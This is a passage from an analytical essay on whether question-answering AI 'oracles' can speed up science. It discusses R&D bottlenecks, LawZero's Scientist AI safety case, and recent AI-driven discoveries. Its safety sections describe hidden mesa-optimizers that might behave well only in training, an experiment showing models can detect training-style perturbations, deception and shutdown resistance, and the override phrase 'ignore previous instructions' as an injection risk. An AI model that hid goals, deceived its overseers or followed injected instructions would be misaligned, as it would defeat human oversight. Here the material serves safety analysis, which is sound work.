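Much of the remaining delay has nothing to do with science. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The Applied Clinical Trials article attributes such gaps to late decisions and poor coordination. Its writer, an executive at a company that runs trials, thinks AI may be most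 valuable for coordinating them. An oracle could forecast which clinics will recruit quickly, but someone would still have to contact them. An agent could also contact them, so this part of the delay favours Gwern's side of the argument.

Drug development suggests that more knowledge is not enough to make innovation easier. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, notes that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, while biology advanced enormously. Researchers may have used up the easy targets, in which case knowledge did help but the problems got harder faster. Still, the figure shows that biology can advance greatly without making drugs cheaper to develop.

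### From discovery to use

Formal research may also contribute less to growth than the economic claim assumes, as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Official estimates put US labour productivity growth at about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 points of that. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, which brings the total for research to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

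Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work across the economy than by doing research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. They also doubt that research is mostly reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job can be done by reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long projects. Agents have since become much better at long projects on a computer, so this objection is now weaker for agents, but it still applies in full to an oracle, which by definition does not carry out projects.

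The one-fifth figure probably understates what knowledge contributes. Firms buy more capital partly because somebody has invented better machines, and the accounts attribute the resulting growth to capital. Better management is also a kind of knowledge, and a factory manager could ask an oracle for advice as easily as a chemist could. The argument is therefore stronger against an AI that only does research than against one that answers anybody's questions. Health is another partial exception, because a longer life is worth much more to people than it adds to measured output. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains from AI research could matter more for well-being than its effect on growth.

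People also fail to use what is already known. Benjamin Jones points out that most of the world's population lives in countries that have been unable to use existing technologies, with consumption 5 to 20 times below that of the richest economies and sometimes 100 times below. Bad government is often the reason. In rich countries, the owners of old equipment and the workers trained to use it have good reasons to resist replacing it. Davidson replied that AI experts could advise workers in real time, for instance by guiding a novice through a plumber's job, and that this would need little new infrastructure. His suggestion is close to an oracle, and it would help people who lack skill, though it wouldn't do much for those who lack materials such as pipes or whose government doesn't let them trade.

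Economists disagree widely about how much these bottlenecks slow AI's effects. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites two estimates for the coming decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Those choices alone changed the estimate at least sevenfold, so neither figure is firm evidence of how severe the bottlenecks are.

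Past technology offers some guidance, because machines have often made one step of production far cheaper. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with one combine harvester. Corn became much cheaper, but the effect on total economic output was modest. Farming's share of the economy has fallen from about half to a couple of per cent, so further improvements to it add little.

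Software may follow the same path. Spending on it is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so Conversable Economist expects that even free software would raise total output only to a limited extent. Erdil and Barnett observed in 2025 that software libraries, and later language models, had automated much of the programming that research needs without dramatically accelerating science. Agents have since produced original mathematics, but mathematics doesn't depend on slow physical processes such as the growth of parasites.

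### Telling sound answers from plausible ones

A shortage of people who can tell which answers are right could become a worse bottleneck as AI improves and lets anyone produce plausible answers for almost nothing.

Suppose it costs *g* to produce a research proposal and *v* to check it, and a share *π* of proposals turn out to be sound. The average cost of each sound proposal is

$$\frac{g+v}{\pi}.$$

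In an example with invented numbers, a scientist writes a proposal for $5,000 and a reviewer checks it for $1,000. If one in five proposals is sound, each sound one costs $30,000. An oracle that wrote equally good proposals for a dollar each would cut this to about $5,000, nearly all of it for checking. But if only one in 50 of its proposals were sound, the cost would rise to about $50,000. The oracle would save money only if more than about one in 30 of its proposals were sound.

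Checking a proposal costs far more in medicine, where it takes a trial, than in mathematics. Benjamin Jones expects mistake-sensitive research to need extra verification steps, and thinks the number of tasks people are willing to hand to an AI could depend on how well it can verify its own work. Scientist AI is meant to help by attaching a probability to each proposal. Reviewers could then start with the most promising ones, but this helps only to the extent that the probabilities are reliable.

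The economist Manh-Hung Nguyen has built a growth model around this problem. Nguyen (2026), in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, divides knowledge into a frontier stock *F* of genuinely new findings and a derivative stock *R* of recombined material, including text written by AI. The quality of the whole is

$$Q=\frac{F}{F+R}.$$

In the baseline version of the model, the productivity of frontier researchers is proportional to *Q*², where *Q* is the share of material that is not derivative. *Q* starts at 0.85, which puts researchers at 72 per cent of their full productivity. If half of all material were derivative, they would be at 25 per cent. The model treats the ability to tell frontier from derivative work as a separate stock, which Nguyen calls epistemic capital. It includes peer review, shared benchmarks and tools for detecting AI text. This stock declines unless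 people invest in it, and faster as derivative material accumulates.

The model contains two traps. In the derivative trap, quality has fallen so low that the frontier shrinks, and research subsidies cannot reverse the decline. In the governance trap, epistemic capital has fallen so low that even the strictest screening cannot restore quality. Nguyen derives both traps mathematically from the model's assumptions, and also derives that policymakers should invest in evaluation first, then screen what enters the record, and only then subsidise research. Some of the proofs rely on conditions that Nguyen confirmed by computer only at the chosen parameter values, and these conditions might fail at other values.

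In a simulation with no policy response, the economy enters the governance trap after 15.1 years and the derivative trap after 24.0. The simulated loss from failing to act is equivalent to 6.8 per cent of consumption. When the economy enters the derivative trap, measured frontier growth is still 2.7 per cent a year, although true growth is about minus 1 per cent, because weakened evaluators count derivative work as new.

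Nguyen collects evidence that evaluation is under strain. By September 2024 language models had modified an estimated 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts. The accuracy of the best tools for detecting AI text fell from about 95 to 74 per cent in under two years. In 2023 journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in a single year for the first time. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of reviewers that microbiology journals had to approach per manuscript rose from 4.8 to 6.8, but this happened between 2016 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Nguyen also treats the share of modified abstracts as a sign of falling quality, but an abstract that a model has polished may report a real discovery.

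The simulated dates rest on further assumptions. The baseline gives no weight to direct observation, so running experiments and talking to colleagues gives researchers no protection against a polluted literature. If such sources could sustain just 8 per cent of full productivity, the derivative trap would disappear, though the governance trap would remain. The model also assumes that AI helps people recombine old ideas much more than it helps them find new ones. That assumption is less safe now that AI systems have produced original mathematics. At the baseline settings, derivative material takes an average of 14.7 years to detect, while journals take about a year and a half to retract randomly generated papers. Nguyen attributes the difference to journals catching only the most blatant cases.

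Still, the order of policies seems sensible even without the dates, because a country that can't tell good research from bad will waste much of what it spends on either. An oracle could use up epistemic capital by overwhelming reviewers with persuasive proposals, or add to it by giving honest probabilities that help them decide where to look. The ministry could find out which its oracle was doing by recording every probability and testing a few compounds from the bottom of the oracle's list as well as those at the top.

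## Can a very capable predictor be trained to have no goals?

LawZero's safety case of July 2026 is the most detailed attempt to show that developers can train a very capable predictor without giving it goals. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal predictor whose answers depend only on evidence. A real predictor will always fall short of this ideal, but they argue that it is very unlikely to do so in a way that causes serious harm.

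Their ideal is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that remain after one adjusts each theory's starting probability, the prior, for how well the theory fits the data:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the prior, *D*<sub>n</sub> is a fixed set of *n* records, *y* is the statement being assessed and *x* is any accompanying context. The Predictor, written *Q*(*y* | *x*), is a neural network that developers train to match the posterior as closely as possible. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest in the sense that it is calculated only from the prior and the data, so no preference about what the answer will lead to can affect it. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

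### One disputed claim, from web page to answer

Suppose a clinic writes on its website that a bark tea cures resistant malaria. An ordinary language model trained on this page would learn to write similar pages. Scientist AI would treat the page differently from the start.

Before training, software rewrites the sentence as a record of who said what: "On 3 March 2026 the clinic stated on its website that bark tea clears resistant malaria." This record is true whether or not the tea works. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and the rewriting "contextualization". They reserve plain factual wording for direct measurements (such as a laboratory's parasite count), program outputs and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act. The rewriting software is one of the parts they have not yet designed.

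The data do not record whether the tea works. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a latent variable, a hidden fact that would help explain the records, so the Predictor must estimate its probability. Whenever a source makes a claim, training must include the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why the source made it. The network therefore practices estimating whether claims are true, even in subjects with few measurements.

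The Explainer, a second trained component, proposes other hidden facts that might matter, such as whether the clinic is careful about what it publishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tea had a 10 per cent chance of working before anyone read the page, and that half of all clinics are careful. A careless clinic would advertise the tea regardless. A careful one would certainly advertise it if it worked, and would do so one time in ten if it didn't. Given the advertisement, the chance that this clinic is careful falls to 16 per cent. The tea has a 53 per cent chance of working if the clinic is careful and still only 10 per cent if it is careless, so the overall probability is

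$$0.16 \times 0.53 + 0.84 \times 0.10 \approx 0.17.$$

The advertisement has raised the probability that the tea works from 10 to 17 per cent. Suppose a hospital that doesn't sell the tea then reports that the tea failed in a trial, and that such a report is seven times as likely if the tea doesn't work as if it does. The probability drops to about 3 per cent.

The Predictor can also answer directly, without averaging over hidden facts. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to intuition and the averaged one to slow reasoning. The two answers should agree, so training penalises the network when its probabilities contradict each other. The Explainer's list of hidden facts also gives the user reasons for the answer.

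Finally, the scaffold decides whether to release the number. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the answer does not. It then compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}).$$

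If Δ reaches a set threshold, the user receives "noprediction". The answer of 3 per cent about the tea should make patients less likely to go without proper treatment, so the scaffold releases it. In a contrasting example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, Δ would be about 3.7, and the scaffold would withhold the answer.

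### What training may not reward

A predictor can acquire goals by imitating people who have them or through reward. Rewriting the training data removes the first source, and consequence invariance deals with the second. This rule forbids developers from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects them to cause, and so excludes several common practices.

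| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the network to a fixed set of past records | Yes | No answer can change the records |
| Rewarding answers that human raters prefer | No | The reward depends on the answer's effect on a reader |
| Rewarding advice that turned out well | No | This gives the network a stake in outcomes, even good ones |
| Keeping whichever saved version forecasts best in use | No | A version could win by making its forecasts come true |
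| Adding later events to the data for a new training run | Yes | They enter as ordinary records and earn the old version nothing |
| Training the network to forecast what an answer would cause | Yes | The score depends on the forecast and not on the outcome |

Bengio and colleagues ban rewarding the predictor even for good outcomes because they want all preferences about the world, including the preference for safety, to be in the scaffold, where people can read them. The rule might allow rewarding correct mathematical proofs, since a proof checker's verdict does not depend on anything the proof causes, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor is not trained by reinforcement learning. LawZero also would not start from an existing language model, except as an experiment, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

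The rule can also be stated mathematically. If two futures are equally probable given the past, swapping them throughout the model of the world should leave training unchanged, because neither future should earn more reward than the other. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The forecast influences the marker, so any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent comes true. A predictor with a goal could move the marker to +10 by favouring "right" in its forecasts whenever the marker was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. But left and right are symmetric here, so a predictor that obeyed the rule would have to favour −10 equally and could not steer the marker to either.

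It could still hold the marker at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The mathematical rule therefore protects only against goals that have an equally probable opposite. More malaria and less malaria, for example, are not opposites in this sense. Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many such symmetries exist in the real world, so in practice consequence invariance relies mostly on the banned practices in the table.

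For forecasts that affect their own truth, such as the forecast of a bank run, the scaffold chooses among the self-consistent ones, as described earlier. The design models the release of a number as an action, which can change later events but cannot be evidence about earlier ones. In symbols, a self-consistent forecast *q* satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\text{release } q)\big).$$

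The term "do" marks an intervention rather than something the Predictor only observes. The scaffold could follow a written rule to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank would be 0.1 rather than 0.9.

### The safety bound

If training succeeded perfectly, the Predictor would equal the posterior. It would then be safe if we also assume that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. But real training stops before that point, and the resulting network could be accurate overall but dangerous.

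To estimate the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues fix a harm *H* and a tolerance. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than the tolerance, compared with a system that never answers. They sort all possible predictors into bands by their training error, so that the predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall. At every step of training,

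$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's share of dangerous predictors.

Suppose there are two bands, and that 2 in a billion random predictors are dangerous in the less accurate band and 5 in a billion in the more accurate one. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is then 5 in a billion. If training multiplies either share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 5 in a million. Say training ends in the more accurate band nine times out of ten. Even if it multiplied both shares by the full 1,000, the chance would be

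$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 4.7 \text{ in a million},$$

which is just inside the bound. The proof is no more than this, because an average cannot exceed its largest part. But if training multiplied the shares by 200 million, the bound would be 1, and it would rule out nothing. The theorem is correct, but it is only useful if both terms are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

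The figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. If they are not, the figure could be very different. Neural networks generalise, so a single mistaken belief, such as that gradual encouragement is always harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 had that belief, one in 100 would be dangerous.

An appendix to the safety case gives a geometric argument that does not assume independence. If a predictor's total error is fixed and spread at random over a million questions, 10,000 of which bear on the harm, about 1 per cent of the error falls on those 10,000. By the appendix's formula, the chance that at least 10 per cent falls there is below 10<sup>−31,000</sup>. This argument also fails if mistakes about harm barely affect the training score, because a predictor could then make large ones and still score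 well. The design therefore requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm.

The argument that *C*<sub>bad</sub> should be small is that consequence invariance leaves training with no signal that favours dangerous predictors, so any concentration of them would be accidental. That is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards outcomes, but an accidental concentration could still be large. *C*<sub>bad</sub> compares trained networks with random ones that are equally accurate. If training usually reaches that accuracy by building networks that can plan, and random networks usually reach it in some other way, dangerous predictors could be far more common among the trained networks than among the random ones.

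Nobody has measured either term, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly. LawZero has not reported training a Predictor. The accurate bands matter most, but random networks almost never fall in them, so sampling random networks would reveal nothing about those bands. Researchers could instead train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding several in one band would refute a claim that they are rare there, but finding none would be weak evidence for it. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 in a million training runs end badly, researchers would need about 600,000 runs without a failure.

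### A goal hidden in the network

The most serious objection is that training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a process inside the network with an aim of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever causes the dangerous errors. A hidden optimizer would have to reveal its aim in the Explainer's reasons or make coordinated errors that those reasons did not support. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which should make a long plan harder to carry out.

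Memory may matter less than this suggests, since copies of one network could each work out the same plan independently. The errors also might not show up in training, because 10,000 bad answers among a billion would hardly change the average score. The reply therefore depends on the claim that such networks are rare, and nobody has measured whether they are.

The Explainer does choose what to consider, but this choice need not involve any preference about the world. The same is true of most of the choices on Gwern's list. This answers Yudkowsky's older objection that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think.

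A hidden optimiser would be most dangerous if it could tell training from use and behave well only in training. The only experiment on LawZero's list of publications is relevant to this risk. The researchers took Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion adjustable connections and disturbed their internal activity while the models processed one sentence. They either switched off some signals, as developers do in a training technique called dropout, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which method they had used.

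All the models could easily find the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell dropout from noise. The largest Qwen model could do this to some degree without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. A network might therefore detect that it is in training even if nothing in the text indicates it. The experiment does not show that any model uses such a clue, and it tested ordinary language models, not the Scientist AI Predictor.

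### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

Even a model with no hidden aim might not report everything it has learned. If developers can check answers only where people already know the truth, a model that reports the truth will get the same score as one that reports what a well-informed person would believe. Their answers differ only where people are mistaken, for example about a compound that passes every test but damages the liver ten years later. Getting the truthful answer in such cases is the hard part of eliciting latent knowledge.

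Scientist AI's two kinds of wording address part of this problem. The Predictor could give a probability of 0.95 that experts call the compound safe, but only 0.4 that it is safe. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Bengio sees this as a way to make a model's beliefs directly available in ordinary language. The Explainer's reasons must also contribute to the answer, because training penalises a reason whose probability does not fit with the rest.

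But this works only if the network learns that factual wording refers to the facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain thousands of records more briefly than a separate explanation for each. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some support from a simplified setting. Each training example pairs one subject with an attribute, then a second subject with its own attribute. Some examples contain random errors, but when the first attribute is true, the second tends to be true as well. A model that represents whether the first attribute is true can therefore predict the second better, so ordinary training favors learning that representation.

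Errors in the toy world are random, whereas people often repeat the same falsehood. If a thousand websites recommend the bark tea because they copied one another, "people believe in the tea" explains their recommendations about as well as "the tea works". Only other evidence, such as blood tests, can separate the two explanations, and many subjects have little such evidence. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as an assumption that needs testing, and suggest checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether they differ in the right way between "X is true" and "someone said X".

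Researchers could also look inside the network, but the tools for this are still unreliable. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that linear classifiers, simple programs commonly used for this, do not reliably detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. A model may also lack enough information to count a statement as either true or false. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that the safety bound does not require a full solution to this problem, because such beliefs would be dangerous only if they led to coordinated errors. That argument is reasonable for deliberate deception, but it would not help a patient whose liver problem the network had detected and could not describe.

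### How close current models come

Exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale because there are too many theories to weigh. Bengio and colleagues reply that an approximation is enough if the scaffold allows a margin for error. If the Predictor's answers were never off by more than 0.02, an answer of 0.03 would show that the posterior was at most 0.05. They add that approximation errors do not in themselves reward a network for steering the world. Both points are fair, but their accuracy results hold only in the limit of ever more data and computing power, and don't establish how much would be enough. On most important questions, nobody could check that the error was within 0.02 either, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior.

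Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used small artificial problems to test whether seven current models already have some of the consistency that Scientist AI needs. In one problem, several sources of uncertain reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper, and the correct probability that it is careful is 25.8 per cent. The plant has an 11.4 per cent chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4 per cent chance if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is 30.7 per cent. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then checked whether a model's direct answer for the overall chance matched the weighted average implied by its other answers.

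The best two models came close, with GPT-6.1 Sol off by an average of 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were much less consistent, even when Potash reworded the questions. The errors varied from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning did not seem to help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900.

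A model's answers were two to five times less accurate when they were badly inconsistent, so a scaffold could use inconsistency as a warning without access to the correct answer. This is encouraging for LawZero, though a predictor could be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Averaging over hidden facts usually did not improve accuracy. The averaged answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. LawZero hopes that its training will change this, and none of the seven models has had that training. The comparison used only 95 problems, but it gives LawZero a baseline to improve on.

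### Doubts about accuracy and about success

Forum critics of the 2025 proposal doubted that a predictor could be accurate if it ignored its own existence, because people would act on its answers and change the world it was describing. The 2026 design largely addresses this objection by modelling each release as an event. The critics also doubted that a system could learn what causes what without experimenting. Genewein and colleagues raised the same question, which remains open and matters more for discovery than for safety.

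Other critics worry about what would happen if the design worked. Like Armstrong, they point out that an honest answer might be a plan to build an agent. A guardrail less capable than the agent it checks might misjudge what the agent is doing. A predictor's answers might also shape its successor's training data, which would let one version influence the next.

Bengio and colleagues answer the last worry by arguing that the predictor earns no reward in its current training run for shaping future data. That is right, but developers could restore the reward by basing each new version on whichever earlier one had done best in use, as companies normally do. The other two worries remain. A guardrail can check a plan only for harms that somebody has specified, and nobody has proved that an honest predictor can tell what a more capable agent is really doing. An honest predictor should at least become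 less certain when it cannot explain an agent's behavior, and a cautious scaffold could then block the action.

### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It concerns one danger, that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues leave several others outside it:

- Honest mistakes. If the data contain no sign that a compound damages the liver, the posterior will miss the danger, and so will a guardrail that copies the posterior perfectly.
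- Misuse. People could put honest answers to harmful ends, and whoever runs the system could remove the guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.
- Agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact.
- Doctored data and trick questions. The design should offer some protection, because "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues do not prove that this is enough.
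- Cases where silence is dangerous. The guardrail treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which it may not be for a doctor with a dying patient.

LawZero also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for deception, because a deceptive answer is inaccurate, but it does not hold for misuse, because a more accurate answer about making a toxin is also more dangerous.

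The table applies these conclusions to the main dangers of agents. It assumes that LawZero can build the Predictor as described and that people use it only to answer questions.

| Danger | Effect of the design | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into outside systems | Removes | The Predictor can only return probabilities and reasons |
| Cheating to complete a task | Removes | It has no tasks to complete and no reward for completing them |
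| Flattering users | Removes the main cause | Training never rewards approval |
| Copying the goals of human writers | Reduces | The data record what people said as claims, but the rewriting may contain errors |
| Hidden goals, deception and resistance to shutdown | Reduces, by an unknown amount | Training does not reward them, but nobody has measured either term of the bound |
| Steering events through self-fulfilling forecasts | Reduces | The scaffold chooses among forecasts by written rules |
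| Misuse by an outside user | Reduces | The guardrail can withhold an answer if it recognises the danger |
| Misuse by whoever controls the system | Leaves | The controller can remove the guardrail |
| Harm from honest mistakes | Leaves mostly | Safety margins help only where the Predictor is uncertain |
| Harm from an agent built on the Predictor | Leaves | The safety case does not cover agents |

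## Can AI make discoveries without acting in the world?

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system which only estimates probabilities could do much of the thinking in science while people run the experiments. LawZero has no such system to test yet, so the evidence comes from other kinds of AI. These vary a great deal in how much they act, and the table sorts the main results roughly by that.

| Result | What the system did | Who chose the question | Who searched | Who checked |
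|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2's protein structures | Returned predictions | Biologists | A neural network | Laboratories, by experiment |
| Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts | Returned predictions | Forecasters | A neural network | Forecasters, against the storms' real paths |
| OpenAI's October 2026 papers | Mostly answered one prompt per problem | OpenAI, from mathematicians' open problems | Usually one agent per problem | A computer for about a third of the problems, people for the rest |
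| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Worked with a mathematician | Mathematicians, since 1859 | The mathematician and Claude | A computer |
| Navier–Stokes result | Worked as a large team on computers | OpenAI, from a list of prize problems | About 10,000 agents | A computer |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | Searched DNA databases as a team | Disputed | About 950 agents | Nobody had established its function by October 2026 |
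| Co-Scientist's biomedical hypotheses | Proposed ideas for laboratory tests | Researchers | A team of agents | Researchers, in the laboratory |

Except perhaps in the enzyme search, people chose every question. That suits an oracle, which has to wait for somebody to ask.

### Systems that only predict

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that laboratories have published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, while databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences. In late 2020 Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence almost as accurately as an experiment. By 2022 anyone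 could download more than 200 million predictions for free.

An oracle can find a great deal in existing experimental data, but someone has to pay for the experiments first. AlphaFold 2 ran no experiments itself, but it learned from 130,000 protein structures that people had determined experimentally. At $100,000 each, those structures would cost $13 billion.

Three studies have measured what scientists did with the predictions, and their findings seem at first to disagree. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab evaluation, reports that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures to the public archive. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) estimates that experiments rose by 41 per cent for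 proteins whose entire shape AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence.

The studies made different comparisons, which may explain much of this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in their field, and say they cannot establish strict causation. Scientists who take up a new tool may have been more productive anyway. The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported the evaluation. Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so work that moved from the second group to the first would look like growth. If laboratories ran 100 experiments on each group and then moved 17 from the second to the first, the well-predicted proteins would have 41 per cent more experiments than the others (117 against 83), but the total would still be 200.

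AlphaFold 2's predictions changed how laboratories work. Data from an X-ray experiment on a protein are hard to interpret without a similar structure as a starting point. For proteins with no similar experimental structure, the share of studies using a starting point rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold 2, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. By the end of the study period, more than half of the structures in this group had a starting point derived from AlphaFold.

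Later research also benefited, but only to a limited extent. Only 8 per cent of the proteins in the curated database that Hill and Stein used had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. Basic research on the others rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on those that already had one. But Hill and Stein found no rise in published tests of whether possible drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, even after three years. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests secret. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2 as to cite ordinary structural biology papers, but researchers who used AlphaFold 2 received no more clinical citations overall and published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

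So the malaria ministry could get the shape of the parasite's pump for free, but to develop a drug it would still have to learn how the pump moves and what binds to it. Economists who write about bottlenecks would expect roughly this.

Weather forecasts are useful much sooner. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well. Hurricanes are an almost ideal subject for an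 oracle. A storm doesn't react to a forecast, so the model cannot make its predictions come true, and within days everyone can see whether they were right.

### Accurate answers without a theory

Neither of these systems gives scientists a theory. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, think this has put science into an "oracular crisis". They use "oracle" more narrowly than usual, for a black box that predicts accurately without showing how its inputs lead to its outputs. In their view, scientific crises used to arise when the data no longer fitted the theory, whereas now predictions can fit the data very well without any theory that people can follow.

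By their definition, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Newton's law of gravity easily meets this standard, since anyone who knows it can see that a heavier planet pulls harder. AlphaFold 2 gives scientists no similar insight into how proteins fold. Kaiser and colleagues cite the chemist Alan Fersht's remark that working out how a protein folds is a different problem from predicting its final shape.

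Kaiser and colleagues describe three ways scientists can respond to a black-box AI. They can accept the black box and use it to find facts, much as they use a microscope. They can try to explain what happens inside it. Or they can ask it for a theory, written in mathematics, that people can test without understanding how the AI produced it. Kaiser and colleagues favour this last option, because scientists have never had to show how their own brains produced a theory. It is also the most promising option for an oracle. LawZero's Explainer is meant to produce reasons that people can read, although nobody yet knows whether those reasons will amount to theories.

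The ministry can choose among four hundred compounds without a theory, but it would need a theory as soon as the parasite evolved a new kind of resistance.

### Hundreds of problems, mostly from one prompt

The most striking discoveries of 2026 were in mathematics, and many of them came from a system very like an oracle. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had set it. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In the prompt, OpenAI told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open", according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). An average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone can buy, uses in three hours of reasoning.

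Some of the results are famous. By one ranking that thezvi cites, the batch dealt with 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One paper concerns matrix multiplication, the operation on tables of numbers that takes up most of the computing time in AI. For very large tables with *n* rows and columns, the best known method had needed about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> steps, and the new one needs about *n*<sup>2.25</sup>. When *n* is a million, the new formula gives about a fifth as many steps. These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

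The model's role was mostly to read a question and return text. It made many choices about which approach to try and when to give up, and thezvi notes that it spent much of its reasoning checking its own work. Gwern thinks that choices of this kind, about what to compute, make a system more intelligent. Here they affected nothing outside the calculation.

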